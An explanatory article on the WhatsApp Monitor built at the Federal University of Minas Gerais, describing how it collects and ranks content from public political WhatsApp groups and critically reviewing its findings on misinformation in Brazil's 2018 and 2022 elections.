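# Fabrício Benevenuto's WhatsApp Monitor: tracking public political groups in Brazilian elections

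## How the WhatsApp Monitor finds, joins and reads public groups

The WhatsApp Monitor (*Monitor de WhatsApp*) is a website that ranks the images, videos, audio messages, links and texts that people post most often in public political WhatsApp groups in Brazil. Fabrício Benevenuto, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, built it with his research group in 2018. They give logins to journalists and researchers they have approved. The monitor is part of Eleições Sem Fake ("Elections Without Fake"), a wider UFMG project to make online campaigning in Brazil more transparent.

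Benevenuto completed his doctorate at UFMG in 2010, and his thesis won a national award as the best in computer science that year, according to his university page, *Fabrício Benevenuto*. He was thinking a lot about the 2016 American election when the project began. In February 2018 he told Machado (2018) that he expected Brazilian campaign committees to exploit everything that had happened there. The São Paulo research foundation FAPESP gave him a grant for 2022 and 2023 under the project's name, and the grant summary, *Elections without fake*, also starts from the American election.

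Brazil voted for president in two rounds in 2018, on 7 and 28 October, and much of the campaign took place on WhatsApp. The American journalism institute Poynter (2018) reported that month that the app had 120 million users in a country of 200 million. About 48% of Brazilians used it to share and discuss news, according to *A System for Monitoring Public Political Groups in WhatsApp* (Resende, Messias and colleagues, 2018), the UFMG group's first description of its system.

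All of that traffic was hard to see from outside. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so no one outside a conversation, including the company, can read its messages. It also has no public posts that researchers can search to find out what is popular, as they can on Twitter. A false story can therefore reach a great many phones before anyone who might check it sees it.

WhatsApp groups are private by default, and their administrators decide who can join. But an administrator can create an invitation link that lets anyone who has it join. Once someone posts that link openly, on Facebook for instance, the group is effectively public. Campaigners often did this in 2018 to recruit members. WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members at the time, so a message spread widely only if people forwarded it from group to group, and someone who belonged to many groups could observe that spread.

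### Finding and joining the groups

The first version of the system began with a list of words about politics and news. *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (Resende, Melo and colleagues, 2019) explains that the list came to include the names of politicians and parties and terms associated with political extremism. Every invitation link contains the text "chat.whatsapp.com", so the researchers searched Google, Twitter and Facebook for that text together with a word from the list, and collected the links they found.

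The researchers found 3,447 distinct links according to the 2018 paper, or 3,444 according to the 2019 one. Both papers report that only 1,828 worked. Most of these had nothing to do with politics, because a search for a politician's name also turns up pages with links to all kinds of groups. So the researchers compared the group names with their word list and kept the matches, which left 127 groups, about 7% of the working links.

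Filtering groups by name lets in any group with a candidate in its title, however little politics its members discuss, and excludes a neighbourhood group that talks only about the election. The search also finds only groups whose administrators wanted strangers to join. Resende and colleagues sorted the 127 groups by theme and counted 30 for news, 26 for debate, 21 for particular ideologies and 8 for the political right in general. Another 18 supported Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing candidate who went on to win, 9 supported the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and 15 followed other parties and candidates. They found no public groups whose main theme was the left in general, and treated the pro-Lula groups as the nearest equivalent. Because the total number of WhatsApp groups in Brazil is not public, nobody could tell whether this imbalance reflects Brazilian WhatsApp as a whole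 or only which groups tend to post their links publicly.

To join the groups, the researchers borrowed a script from Garimella and Tyson (2018), in *WhatsApp, Doc?*, a study of public groups on any subject in any country. The script needs one working phone with a WhatsApp account. The researcher scans a code with the phone to link the account to WhatsApp Web, the browser version of the app. Selenium, a tool for automating browsers, then opens the invitation links and joins the groups with little human help. Garimella and Tyson joined 200 groups this way, picked at random from a list of 2,500, and got data from 178 of them. The UFMG researchers divided their 127 groups among three phones.

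During the campaign, Benevenuto told Poynter that the team, by then using five phones, had automated everything except joining groups: "Just the step of entering the groups is what we do manually." The papers consistently describe joining as automatic, but they also describe a person reading the group names and removing groups unrelated to politics. Benevenuto may have meant that step. The difference has little effect on the data, since in either case a person decided which groups counted as political.

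### Reading messages as a member

The system can read messages without breaking WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption because the UFMG phones are members of the groups. The encryption protects a message between the sender's phone and the other members' phones, where the app decrypts it. The software copies the decrypted messages from the UFMG phones. The system receives only what is sent to the groups it has joined, so it cannot read private groups or one-to-one chats, or follow a message that leaves the monitored groups.

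The UFMG system reads messages in the browser. WhatsApp offers no official way for software to collect messages for this purpose, so the team used an open-source program that goes through the WhatsApp Web page and extracts the contents of each group. For this step, Garimella and Tyson instead decrypted the file in which WhatsApp stores messages on the phone, using a key they recovered from the device.

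Melo, Benevenuto and colleagues (2021), in *Monitor de WhatsApp*, set out the whole sequence as it stood three years later:

1. A phone in the groups stays connected to WhatsApp Web, which runs in a Firefox browser on a university server.
2. A script goes through the groups and extracts the messages.
3. The script saves each message as a structured record, with its group, sender, date, time, type and text.
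4. It downloads the images, videos and audio files.
5. A second script compares the items and puts copies of the same thing together.
6. The system stores each set of copies in a database, along with every occasion on which someone posted one.
7. The website draws on that database when a user picks a date.

The cycle ran once a day. Between 27 April and 30 May 2018, it collected 210,609 messages from 6,314 users in the first 127 groups. About 169,000 were texts, 21,132 were images, 14,324 were videos and 5,999 were audio messages. The researchers replaced names and phone numbers with codes and kept only the area code, which shows roughly where in Brazil a user's number comes from.

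Researchers had studied WhatsApp before, mostly by interviewing people or asking volunteers to hand over data from their phones. A later review of the field, *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), describes the change as a shift from working with users to working as users. Another Brazilian study, *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups* (2019), was limited to 120 public groups because it needed real devices with valid SIM cards and the phones ran short of memory. The UFMG team faced the same limit. New members also receive only what is posted after they join, so the record of each group starts on the day a research phone joined it.

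### Counting copies without share totals

Unlike posts on Facebook or Twitter, WhatsApp messages have no public count of likes and shares. If forty people post the same picture in forty groups, the collection holds forty separate messages with nothing to connect them. The dashboard's ranking therefore depends entirely on step 5, the matching of copies. This step produces a share count, which measures how often the same item appeared in the monitored groups, not how many people saw it.

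The hard part is deciding what "the same" means, and the system decides it differently for each kind of item.

The system computes a perceptual hash, a short code based on how a picture looks, and treats images with the same code as copies. In its usual form, the program it uses, pHash, shrinks the picture to a small grey square, measures the broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each pattern depending on whether it is stronger or weaker than the middle value. Saving a photo at lower quality changes thousands of pixels slightly but keeps the broad patterns, so the code usually stays the same. Cropping the picture or adding a wide border can change the code, in which case the system records it as a new image. The system may also treat two versions of a poster as copies when they differ only in one small line of print, even if that line gives a false date.

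Audio and video files each get an MD5 checksum, a code computed from the file's exact contents. Changing a single byte produces a completely different code, even if the file sounds or looks the same. Melo, Messias and colleagues (2019) defend this choice in *WhatsApp Monitor* on the grounds that people tend to forward audio and video unaltered. Forwarding alone does leave the file intact, so the argument holds for most copies, but not for recordings that someone has trimmed or converted to another format.

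Share counts for images and audio files are not directly comparable, because the system usually groups recompressed copies of an image but lists converted copies of a recording separately. Suppose users post a voice message 40 times, then one of them converts the file and users post the new version another 25 times. The system lists two recordings, one with 40 shares and one with 25, even though they sound the same. A photo recompressed after its fortieth post and then posted another 25 times will usually appear as one image with 65 shares. A journalist who compares these counts will tend to underrate the popularity of audio and video.

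For texts the system uses the Jaccard index, which compares the sets of words in two messages:

J(A, B) = (words in both A and B) ÷ (words in A or B or both)

If one message has 20 distinct words, another has 22, and they share 18, then together they contain 20 + 22 − 18 = 24 distinct words, and their score is 18/24 = 0.75. Scores range from 0 for messages with no words in common to 1 for messages with identical sets of words. Melo and colleagues' 2019 description does not give the cut-off for counting a message as a copy, so it is unclear whether 0.75 is enough.

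The index works reasonably well for WhatsApp texts because people add a greeting or delete a line before forwarding a message. But it doesn't measure meaning. Adding the word "not" to a message of 20 distinct words gives a score of 20/21, or 0.95, although the two versions contradict each other. The system leaves out very short texts because "good morning" would otherwise top the list every day. The dashboard showed only texts of more than 200 characters in 2019, and of more than 140 characters by 2021. Two links match only if their addresses are identical.

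In the spring of 2018 Resende and colleagues counted 1,331 repeats among the 21,132 images, about 6%. The share was about 4.5% for videos and for audio messages. Most of what people posted appeared only once, and the ranking is meant to bring up the small part that was repeated.

### What the dashboard shows

A user logs in, picks a date and sees that day's items by type, with the most shared first. Clicking on an image shows how many times it was shared and the names of the groups where it appeared, and another button runs a Google reverse image search to find where else it has appeared online. By 2021 users could also choose a week, a month or any other period, and see how many different people had posted an item. The same software ran an Indian version, which held data from that country's 2019 election and which Melo and colleagues no longer updated, and an Indonesian version that still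 collected new messages every day.

The number of different senders helps distinguish items that many people share from items that a few accounts broadcast, which share counts alone cannot do. In Eleições Sem Fake's *Pesquisa Eleitoral no WhatsApp* (2022), a report on messages about opinion polls, the most shared text between 16 August and 6 September 2022 appeared 124 times, posted by 105 users in 87 groups. The fourth most shared text appeared 73 times in 72 groups, but only five users posted it. The most shared image had 13 shares, all from a single user who put it in 13 groups on the same day.

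### From 127 groups to more than 1,200

The collection grew from 141 groups during the national truck drivers' strike of May and June 2018 to 364 during the campaign for the first round of the election, from 16 August to 7 October, according to Resende and colleagues. Fact-checkers who used the dashboard for the same weeks worked with 347. The collection had more than 900 groups in 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2022. By October 2024 it had passed 1,200, according to Silva, Kansaon and colleagues in *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0*.

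Monitoring more groups gives a better view but makes it hard to compare one year with another. Fifty shares of an image would saturate a sample of 127 groups but be a modest number in 1,200. Even the larger sample covers only some of the public groups. In October 2018, when the team was following about 350 groups, Benevenuto told Poynter that there were thousands, and that the researchers had eventually decided to search for the names of politicians.

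Journalists and researchers used the first version until December 2022. Silva and colleagues presented version 2.0 at a Brazilian database conference in October 2024. It finds groups the same way and still reads only public ones, but the team rebuilt nearly everything else. The first version downloaded messages once a day. In the new one, a program that controls the phones passes on each message as it arrives. A series of small services then extracts the media, checks whether images are fit to display, and processes text and sound. The website can now show an item the same day instead of the next morning.

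A journalist who has received a suspicious picture can upload it to check whether it has appeared in the groups. The system computes two perceptual hashes of the picture and looks for images with similar hashes, so the match no longer has to be exact. Uploaded audio and video files must still match exactly, because the system searches for them by checksum.

One addition is Whisper, a speech recognition program from OpenAI that turns audio messages and the soundtracks of videos into text. Another converts all text into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search can then find a message that makes the same claim in other words, which the Jaccard index would miss. In the earlier example of the converted voice message, the ranking would still list two recordings, since Silva and colleagues kept the MD5 checksum for grouping. But the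 two transcripts should be nearly the same, so a text search should find both. Silva and colleagues report no test of the transcripts or the search, so it is unclear how often this works on Brazilian voice messages, which come with background noise, slang and regional accents.

The last new feature is a toxicity score for texts, which comes from OpenAI's moderation service. It measures hostile or abusive language, not truth, so a politely worded fabrication will score low. The trend page sorts items by share count, then by the number of users who posted them, then by the number of groups, and does not use the toxicity score. A few busy accounts can therefore still push an item above one that many more people shared.

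It is uncertain whether the system is running in December 2026. The 2024 paper, the most recent account of the Monitor's operation, described a working website and published the collector's code. Benevenuto continued to research public WhatsApp groups, and in 2025 he co-wrote a study of vaccine messages with dos Santos, Reis and colleagues, *Caracterização da (Des)Informação das Narrativas sobre Vacinação em Grupos Públicos no WhatsApp*. But that study does not show that journalists can still log in, because a study of collected messages can appear long after the collecting has stopped.

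## What the groups shared in the 2018 election

The largest UFMG study of the election covers the first-round campaign, from 16 August to 7 October 2018. In those 53 days Resende and colleagues collected 789,914 messages from 18,725 users in 364 groups. Each phone number counts as one user, so someone with two numbers counts twice. About three quarters of the messages, 591,162, were plain text. The rest were 110,954 images, 73,310 videos and 14,488 audio messages. The texts contained 92,654 links, 45% of them unique.

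Traffic rose as the vote approached. Users posted more than 6,100 images a day on the busiest days of the final week. Audio peaked at 1,002 messages two days before the vote, compared with a daily average of about 270 over the whole period. A few users and groups accounted for much of the traffic. One user posted 1,612 images, roughly 30 a day, and one group, "#BOLSONARO PRESIDENTE", received 4,320.

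Three volunteers labelled the 100 most shared images by content, and an image got a label if at least two of them chose it. About 80% were political and 20% gave the opinions of well-known people. News and activism were also common, and none of the 100 was an advertisement. The volunteers' agreement score was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Resende (2019), in *Analyzing Information Dissemination in Publicly Accessible Politically Oriented WhatsApp Groups*, a master's thesis on the same data, reports a similar exercise with 76% political images and 30% opinions. Agreement on the opinion label was only 0.19, so the finding that most images were political is reliable, but the share giving opinions is very uncertain.

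### Two ways of finding false images

The researchers relied on professional fact-checkers to judge what was true. They gave 61 of the most shared images to Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency. Lupa set aside 14 that made no factual claim. Of the other 47, it rated 17 as misinformation and 5 as true. The remaining 25 were misleading or inconclusive, meaning that public information did not support them.

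That last category is the largest, and also the vaguest because it mixes misleading pictures with claims that nobody could settle. The UFMG group's later paper *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) summarizes the result by saying that only 10% of the 61 images were true. The 10% is actually 5 out of 47, and it doesn't mean that the other 90% were false.

Lupa also made a separate check, which people often quote in place of this one. It covered the 50 images that appeared most often in 347 of the monitored groups over the same weeks. Poynter reported that 8 were completely false, 16 were real pictures taken out of context, 4 were completely true and the other 22 were somewhere in between. The images in both checks came from much the same groups, so the two sets probably share many images. The second check is therefore poor confirmation of the first, and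 adding the two counts together would count some images twice.

The other method was automatic. A script submitted images to Google's reverse image search and checked the results for pages from six Brazilian fact-checking sites. When it found one, it labelled the image with the verdict on that page. According to Resende's thesis, the script searched only for images that users had posted more than once, 13,688 of about 69,700 distinct images. Google returned results for 12,319 of those, and the script labelled 70 as false.

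The two methods had only two images in common, so together they found 17 + 70 − 2 = 85 misinformation images. Resende and colleagues call all other images "unchecked". An unchecked image may be true or false, or may make no claim. In *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020), Reis, Melo and colleagues released a public collection of fact-checked false images from this election and India's 2019 election.

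The two images that both methods found are fabrications. One, the most popular image of the whole period, shows the former president Dilma Rousseff beside Fidel Castro. Rousseff was 11 years old when the original photograph of Castro was taken, so the adult Rousseff must have been added later. The other puts Lula next to the man who stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally that September, to suggest that Lula was involved in the attack.

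Users posted the 85 images 1,168 times, in 157 groups. Those groups were a little over 40% of the total, but the posts made up only about 1% of all images posted. The 1% figure is much lower than Lupa's because Lupa looked only at the most shared images, where misleading material was far more common.

The true rate of false images must be higher than 1%, though it is hard to say by how much. The automatic search found only 2 of the 17 images that Lupa rated as misinformation, even though other agencies had already checked all 17 and they were among the most shared in the collection. This casts doubt on Resende and colleagues' expectation that they had caught most of the misinformation images, especially the influential ones. If the search missed the same share elsewhere, the 70 images it found would imply a total of about 600. That estimate is weak because it rests on two images, but it suggests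 that the unchecked images include many false ones.

### How fast the images spread, and where they appeared first

Resende and colleagues then compared how misinformation and unchecked images spread. They measured each image's lifetime, from its first post to its last, and its burst times, the gaps between consecutive posts across all groups. Lifetimes were similar, with around 70% of each set lasting no more than 100 hours. Burst times were shorter for misinformation. About 60% were under 100 minutes, compared with 40% for unchecked images.

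Any popular image would be expected to have shorter gaps between posts, so the shorter gaps do not show that false images spread faster because they are false. Suppose two images both last 100 hours, and users post one of them 3 times and the other 11 times. The average gap is 50 hours for the first and 10 hours for the second. The misinformation images averaged about 14 posts each, compared with about 4 for unchecked images that appeared more than once.

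The misinformation images in the sample were popular partly because of how the researchers found them. Lupa worked from a list of the most shared images, the script skipped anything posted only once, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims already circulating widely. A fairer test would compare false images with true ones posted equally often, but Resende and colleagues had too few images rated true to do this.

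Their best-known result is about where images appeared first. They compared the date of an image's first post in the monitored groups with the date on which Google first indexed it on the web:

| | Web first | Same day | WhatsApp first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation images | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Unchecked images | 95% | 2% | 3% |

The paper suggests that WhatsApp acted as a source of misinformation for the rest of the web, but its numbers are inconsistent. Its introduction gives 30% where its results give 35%. For all campaign images, it says 80% appeared on the web first, 14% appeared on both the same day, and 6% appeared on WhatsApp first. These figures and the row for unchecked images can't both be right, because nearly every image in the collection is unchecked.

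The method also makes this result more likely. The script found 70 of the 85 images through a fact-checker's page, and Resende's thesis confirms that the analysis counted fact-checkers' pages as part of the web. If a false picture spreads only on WhatsApp until an agency debunks it, the agency's article is its first appearance on the web, so the picture counts as having moved from WhatsApp to the web. An unchecked picture that never leaves WhatsApp has no web date, so it drops out of the comparison.

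The age of the images also matters. Misinformation images that started on the web took an average of 425 days to reach the groups, and unchecked images took 511, so people in the groups were evidently sharing a lot of old pictures. Fact-checkers in an election year mostly examine new claims, and a new picture has had little time to appear anywhere else.

Google's date is only approximate. Google can index a page well after someone publishes it, and it doesn't index closed Facebook groups, so an image may seem to have appeared on WhatsApp first when it didn't. The opposite error is also possible, because an image may have passed through private chats for days before it reached a monitored group. Some false images probably did appear in WhatsApp groups before they reached the open web, but the contrast between 35% and 3% depends too much on the method to show how often that happened.

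The researchers also mapped which groups posted the misinformation images first, and a few groups were often first. The group that was first most often also had the most users and the most images overall, so its size and activity alone may explain why.

### False texts and voice messages

Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019) extended the work to text in *Analyzing Textual (Mis)Information Shared in WhatsApp Groups*, and Resende's thesis describes the method in detail. They left out messages under 180 characters and treated two texts as copies if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.7. Grouping the copies reduced 59,979 long messages to 37,674 distinct texts.

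To find the false ones, Resende collected 1,234 claims that the six fact-checking sites had rated false in 2018. The next step was to turn each text and each claim into a list of word weights, with rarer words counting for more, and compare the lists by cosine similarity:

cos(m, s) = (m · s) ÷ (‖m‖ × ‖s‖)

Here *m* is the list for a WhatsApp message and *s* the list for a fact-checker's summary of a claim. The score is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. In a hand-checked sample of 100 messages, no true match scored below 0.4, so 0.4 became the cut-off. People then read every message above it and threw out those debunking the claim. That left 69 false texts, which users had posted 578 times. This is again about 1% of the messages searched.

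Many of the 69 false texts were rumours about government economic plans, such as a supposed bill from Lula's Workers' Party to confiscate people's assets. Others attacked or promoted candidates. One falsely said that Bolsonaro wanted to dismiss teachers en masse and move all education online, while another promoted a fake recording of a popular priest, Marcelo Rossi, supporting him. Some had nothing to do with the election, including advice from a "Professor Tchen Horin" that hot lemonade can save your life. Half of the false texts contained a link, compared with 32% of the unchecked ones. The false texts also often read like chain letters, with warnings and pleas to pass the message on.

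False texts lasted longer than other texts. Half of them were still being shared after 10 days, while most unchecked texts disappeared within a day. But false texts were reposted at longer intervals, the reverse of the result for images. About 10% of the gaps between posts of false texts were under three minutes, against 20% for unchecked texts. Resende suspects that spammers explain the difference, because they repost their advertisements at short intervals. These figures do not support a general rule that falsehood travels faster on WhatsApp.

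*Analyzing the Use of Audio Messages in WhatsApp Groups* (Maros, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) extends the period to the second round on 28 October and reports 28,593 audio messages in 330 groups. That is nearly twice the total up to the first round, so the three weeks between the rounds seem to have produced about as much audio as the seven and a half weeks before them.

Maros and colleagues matched converted copies of the same recording, which the dashboard lists separately, using Chromaprint, a program that compares how recordings sound. They counted two recordings as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.9 out of 1. In a test of 300 pairs, every pair above that score was a true match. The 28,593 messages contained 8,505 distinct recordings, and users had posted the most popular one 270 times.

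About 17% of the campaign recordings were music, mostly election jingles. Music spread further than speech, and the ten most shared pieces were all propaganda for Bolsonaro. Among the spoken recordings, men were the main speakers far more often than women, but the speaker's gender made no significant difference to how widely a recording spread.

To look for misinformation, the researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and compared them with fact-checks, as they had done with the texts. They examined the 300 closest matches by hand and found that 100 contained misinformation. Those 300 were the recordings most likely to repeat a known falsehood, so the one-third share can't be applied to all voice messages. The false recordings appeared in 9.46 groups on average, compared with 2.51 for the unchecked ones. Maros and colleagues call this "376% more groups", but it is 3.8 times as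 many, or about 277% more. As with the images, this comparison calls for caution because fact-checkers are more likely to hear about a recording that is already popular.

### Comparing left and right

The UFMG data are not much use for comparing the two political sides. They include more right-wing groups than left-wing ones, a bias that Resende acknowledges, so a count of false images by side would partly reflect that imbalance. Lupa found that both left and right shared false or misleading pictures, according to Poynter.

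Bursztyn and Birnbaum (2019), in *Thousands of Small, Constant Rallies*, collected a separate sample at Northwestern University in the United States. They started with about 100 invitation links from the web, then searched the groups they joined for links to more. By repeating this, they followed between 700 and 800 groups from 1 September to 1 November 2018. They kept the 232 whose photo, title and description all openly supported a candidate. Of these, 175 backed Bolsonaro. The other 57 backed Fernando Haddad, who ran in Lula's place and lost in the second round, or Ciro Gomes or Marina Silva, who were eliminated in the first round.

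The right-wing groups averaged about 13,700 messages each, compared with 7,500 for the left-wing groups. Images, video and audio made up 47% of messages on the right and 30% on the left. Just under 12% of messages on both sides contained links, but 56% of the right's links led to YouTube, compared with 44% of the left's. When users who shared a group are counted as linked, 95% of right-wing users formed one connected network, compared with 80% of left-wing users, which gave messages more routes to nearly everyone on the right.

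Some of that connectedness may come from the method, because finding new groups through links posted in old ones will turn up groups that are connected to each other. The method also worked much better on the right. Bursztyn and Birnbaum found that users from the federal capital and users with foreign numbers were heavily overrepresented compared with the electorate, and warned that some of the foreign numbers could be fake accounts. They didn't check whether any of the messages were true.

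The journalist Daniel Avelar examined 11,957 viral messages from 296 political groups for a master's dissertation at Swansea University, which was the basis for a 2019 analysis in the Guardian. He reported in Poynter (2019) that almost 39% of the messages contained something fact-checkers had found false and 3% contained verified facts. Nobody had checked the other 58%. Avelar also estimated that voters who saw only pro-Bolsonaro content on WhatsApp were up to 15 times more likely than other users to encounter misinformation.

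The 39% is a share of viral messages, so it is comparable to Lupa's results, not to the 1% of all images. The 15-fold figure is the best evidence here that the right saw more falsehood, but it is an upper limit and is based on what people posted in groups, not on records of what individual voters read. Avelar says the findings cannot be generalised to all WhatsApp users in Brazil.

### Private chats and votes

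The UFMG researchers note in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* that most WhatsApp conversation takes place in private chats. They argue that public groups are still the backbone of misinformation campaigns, because their members are politically active and some accounts use automated tools to flood them with content. This is a good reason to study the groups, but it doesn't show that their content was typical of what most Brazilians received. There is no larger sample to check them against, and *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) states that encryption makes it impossible to capture a representative sample of WhatsApp.

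Other projects asked people to send in messages they had received. This method can reach private chats, but it collects what people find suspicious enough to report. Comprova, a coalition of Brazilian newsrooms, used it in 2018. According to First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, the text Comprova received most often, 541 times, accused the electoral authority of inflating the number of absentee ballots and null votes. Comprova received few messages about a rumour that Haddad had given children "erotic baby bottles", though the press had covered it heavily. The fact-checking agency Aos Fatos gathered more than 700 false or misleading posts from over 6,000 users. Its director writes in Noema's *Did WhatsApp help Bolsonaro win the Brazilian presidency?* that the posts were aimed largely at right-leaning political groups, churches, business associations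 and military groups.

Many people have credited WhatsApp with Bolsonaro's victory. *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil* cites research that describes the app as particularly instrumental in cementing it. The data from the groups can't be used to test this claim. It is impossible to tell from a share count who believed an image, and the UFMG researchers had kept no names or phone numbers, so they couldn't ask anyone how they voted. Many members had also joined groups named after a candidate they presumably already supported.

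Surveys of belief don't settle the question either. Bursztyn and Birnbaum cite one in which 90% of Bolsonaro's supporters thought that widely shared false stories were true. Those stories may have led people to support him, or people may have believed them because they already supported him. Finding out would require comparing the behavior of similar voters who did and didn't see the messages, and neither the Monitor nor any of these other samples has the data to do this.

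## How journalists, fact-checkers and authorities used the data, 2018 to 2026

The UFMG team was already collecting messages during the truck drivers' strike of May 2018, but Melo and colleagues count the system's users only from that October's election. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (Reis, Murai and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than a hundred journalists and three fact-checking agencies used the system as a source during the campaign.

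One partner was Comprova, a newsroom coalition. Its journalists, from 24 media companies, produced 146 reports between June and October 2018, according to Reis and colleagues' paper on the fact-checked image dataset. It is unclear how many of those reports began with something on the dashboard, because Comprova could also choose from messages sent by the public.

Lupa, too, had relied on messages from readers, which can alert an agency to a hoax but don't show how far it has spread. Lupa used the monitor to pick out the 50 most common images of the first-round campaign, then rated them. Its director, Cristina Tardáguila, used the ratings in a New York Times op-ed with researchers from UFMG and the University of São Paulo, Poynter reported.

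The result changed as people repeated it. Reis and colleagues cite the op-ed for the claim that 88% of the most popular images were fake or misleading. Lupa's counts, as Poynter reports them, don't match that figure. Of the 50 images, 48% were false or out of context, and 92% were not rated completely true.

### The week before the runoff

Poynter also used the dashboard itself, to review the most shared items in the week before the second round on 28 October 2018. Four of the hoaxes it found show what the counts looked like:

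| Claim | Rank that day | Users | Groups | Fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo shows a *Folha de S.Paulo* journalist hugging Haddad | 4th image, 23 October | 79 | 51 | 27 October |
| Votes cast after 4 p.m. will not count, because of daylight saving time | 2nd text, 24 October | 8 | 7 | 28 October |
| A poll gives Bolsonaro 77% | 1st text, 26 October | 41 | 33 | 27 October |
| Ayrton Senna's sister will let Bolsonaro use the racing driver's victory song | 1st video, 26 October | 106 | 83 | 27 October |

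An item could rank high even if few people shared it, and eight were enough to make the daylight saving message the second most shared text of the day. The rank could also understate an item's spread. The top image of 22 October showed voting machines, supposedly loaded with votes for Haddad, in the back of a pickup truck. Seventy-four users had posted it in 46 groups, but screenshots of it, which were counted separately, appeared in another 117 groups during the week.

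The dashboard did not help determine what was true. The regional electoral court in Amazonas confirmed that the truck belonged to the state and said it had found nothing wrong with the machines. Lupa established that the photo of the hug dated from 2012 and showed a different woman. This work took time, and Aos Fatos debunked the daylight saving message on election day, four days after it reached second place.

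It isn't clear that the monitor led the agencies to these hoaxes. Facebook users had flagged the photo, the video and the daylight saving message to fact-checkers, so for those three Poynter may have used the monitor only to measure the spread of hoaxes the agencies already knew about. The monitor also missed a message that reached Aos Fatos directly, which falsely said it was a crime to photograph the slip showing where a person votes.

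### 300 users, and two official partners

By July 2021 the team had approved access for more than 300 people, though this figure doesn't show how many logged in regularly. Melo and colleagues list stories based on the data in the BBC, the Guardian, El País, O Globo and other outlets. Comprova kept using the Monitor between elections. In November 2019, for example, it debunked an audio message claiming that Mercedes had sold out its production in Brazil, a story that made the economy look stronger than it was.

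Academics outside UFMG used the system mainly as an archive. WhatsApp doesn't store messages for long and many users delete theirs, so researchers who later wanted to study the 2018 campaign had few other sources. These academics used the data to study campaign strategy in 2018, false stories about public universities, and how COVID-19 misinformation turned the pandemic into a partisan argument.

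The dealings with public authorities are harder to establish. Melo and colleagues write that in 2018 UFMG was a partner of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs and regulates Brazilian elections. But in the October 2018 notice they cite, the court said only that it was considering a partnership with a university to curb fake news on WhatsApp. By then the election was nearly over, and it is unclear whether the court signed anything or acted on the data.

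The 2020 partnership with the state prosecutors of Minas Gerais is better supported, though it covered more than WhatsApp. The prosecutors had an agreement with UFMG to improve their ability to analyse data, and the monitor was one of several projects under it. Melo and colleagues mention no investigation that used the monitor.

Júnior, Melo and colleagues (2022) write in *Telegram Monitor* that the TSE, Brazil's electoral court, had partnered with the project for that year's election. They explain how the court could use the system to learn of campaigns against the electoral process, but they were writing months before the vote and had no results to report.

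### The Telegram Monitor

In 2022, the court was interested in Telegram, a rival messaging app. The company had no office in Brazil and had so far ignored the Brazilian authorities. Telegram groups could have up to 200,000 members, and its channels, which were one-way feeds, had no audience limit. The UFMG team built a second website, the Telegram Monitor, which ranked content from 232 political groups and channels much as the WhatsApp Monitor did. About two thirds had more than 256 members, WhatsApp's group limit in 2018, and some channels had more than a million.

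Telegram was also much easier to study. It has an official interface that lets software collect messages, and a new member can usually see a group's whole history, neither of which WhatsApp offered the team.

Júnior and colleagues used the message history to measure how traffic had grown. The monitored groups and channels carried about 20,000 messages a week in 2020 and almost 80,000 in early 2021. Some of that growth may come from the selection, because the team chose groups it could find when it built the system. The earlier figures therefore omit groups that were busy in 2020 but had since closed.

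### Messages about polls in 2022

The most detailed example of the monitor's use in the 2022 campaign is Eleições Sem Fake's report on opinion polls, which the investigative news outlet Agência Pública carried on its website. The researchers searched three weeks of messages for the word *pesquisa* and two longer phrases containing it. They found 5,314 messages from 2,245 users in 580 active groups.

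*Pesquisa* can mean an opinion poll, but also research or a survey. Only 1,396 of the matches were for *pesquisa eleitoral*, "election poll", and 316 were for the plural. The tenth most shared image came with a text about obesity research at UFMG's school of nursing. So an unknown number of the 5,314 messages containing the word had nothing to do with the election.

The most shared text was presented as a poll taken "today", with Bolsonaro winning in every state, from 54.55% in Mato Grosso do Sul to 82.41% in Santa Catarina. The report does not assess whether the poll was real, but that is hard to believe. The text's summary sorts the states into bands that add up to 26, not the stated total of 27, because it leaves out one of the six places above 70%. The text also includes a call for readers to show that the people want "renewal", a strange slogan for a sitting president, so someone may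 have adapted it from an older message. It contains a warning that newspapers and television will not report the result, and a request to send it to at least ten contacts.

Many people posted that text about once each. Other items came from a handful of accounts that posted again and again:

| Item | Posts | Users | Posts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-by-state "poll" | 124 | 105 | 1.2 |
| Links to Pensando Direita, a right-wing site | 363 | 12 | 30 |
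| Links to Auditoria Cidadã, a campaign about public debt | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| Links to an online questionnaire on a finance-themed site | 545 | 420 | 1.3 |

Pensando Direita accounted for five of the ten most shared texts, each posted by between five and eight users. In all, twelve accounts were responsible for half of a list that a journalist might take as a guide to what people in the groups were talking about. The same thing happened on a smaller scale on the left, where two users posted a text about Lula's rise in a Rio de Janeiro poll 43 times in 16 groups.

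A count like this is good evidence that a few accounts were distributing the links, but it can't show who ran them. Twelve phone numbers could belong to the site's staff, a paid agency, enthusiastic readers or one person with several SIM cards. The times of the posts would help show whether the posting was automated, since nobody can paste a link into 72 groups by hand in a few seconds, but the report gives only the date each text first appeared.

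The opposite pattern, with a hundred people posting once each, isn't reliable evidence of real popularity. The questionnaire was the most shared link in the collection, appearing in 245 groups, and had almost the same ratio of posts to users as the false poll. Two similar links, on sites named after coupons and credit cards, came second and third. The report doesn't explain what they were or why they matched, but their addresses contained the words for "survey" or "poll". Offers of this kind often require people to forward the link before they can claim a prize. If that happened here, hundreds of people spread it without coordinating or caring about it. An organised campaign could also produce the same numbers by asking each supporter to post a message once.

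### Ranking images by how likely they are to be false

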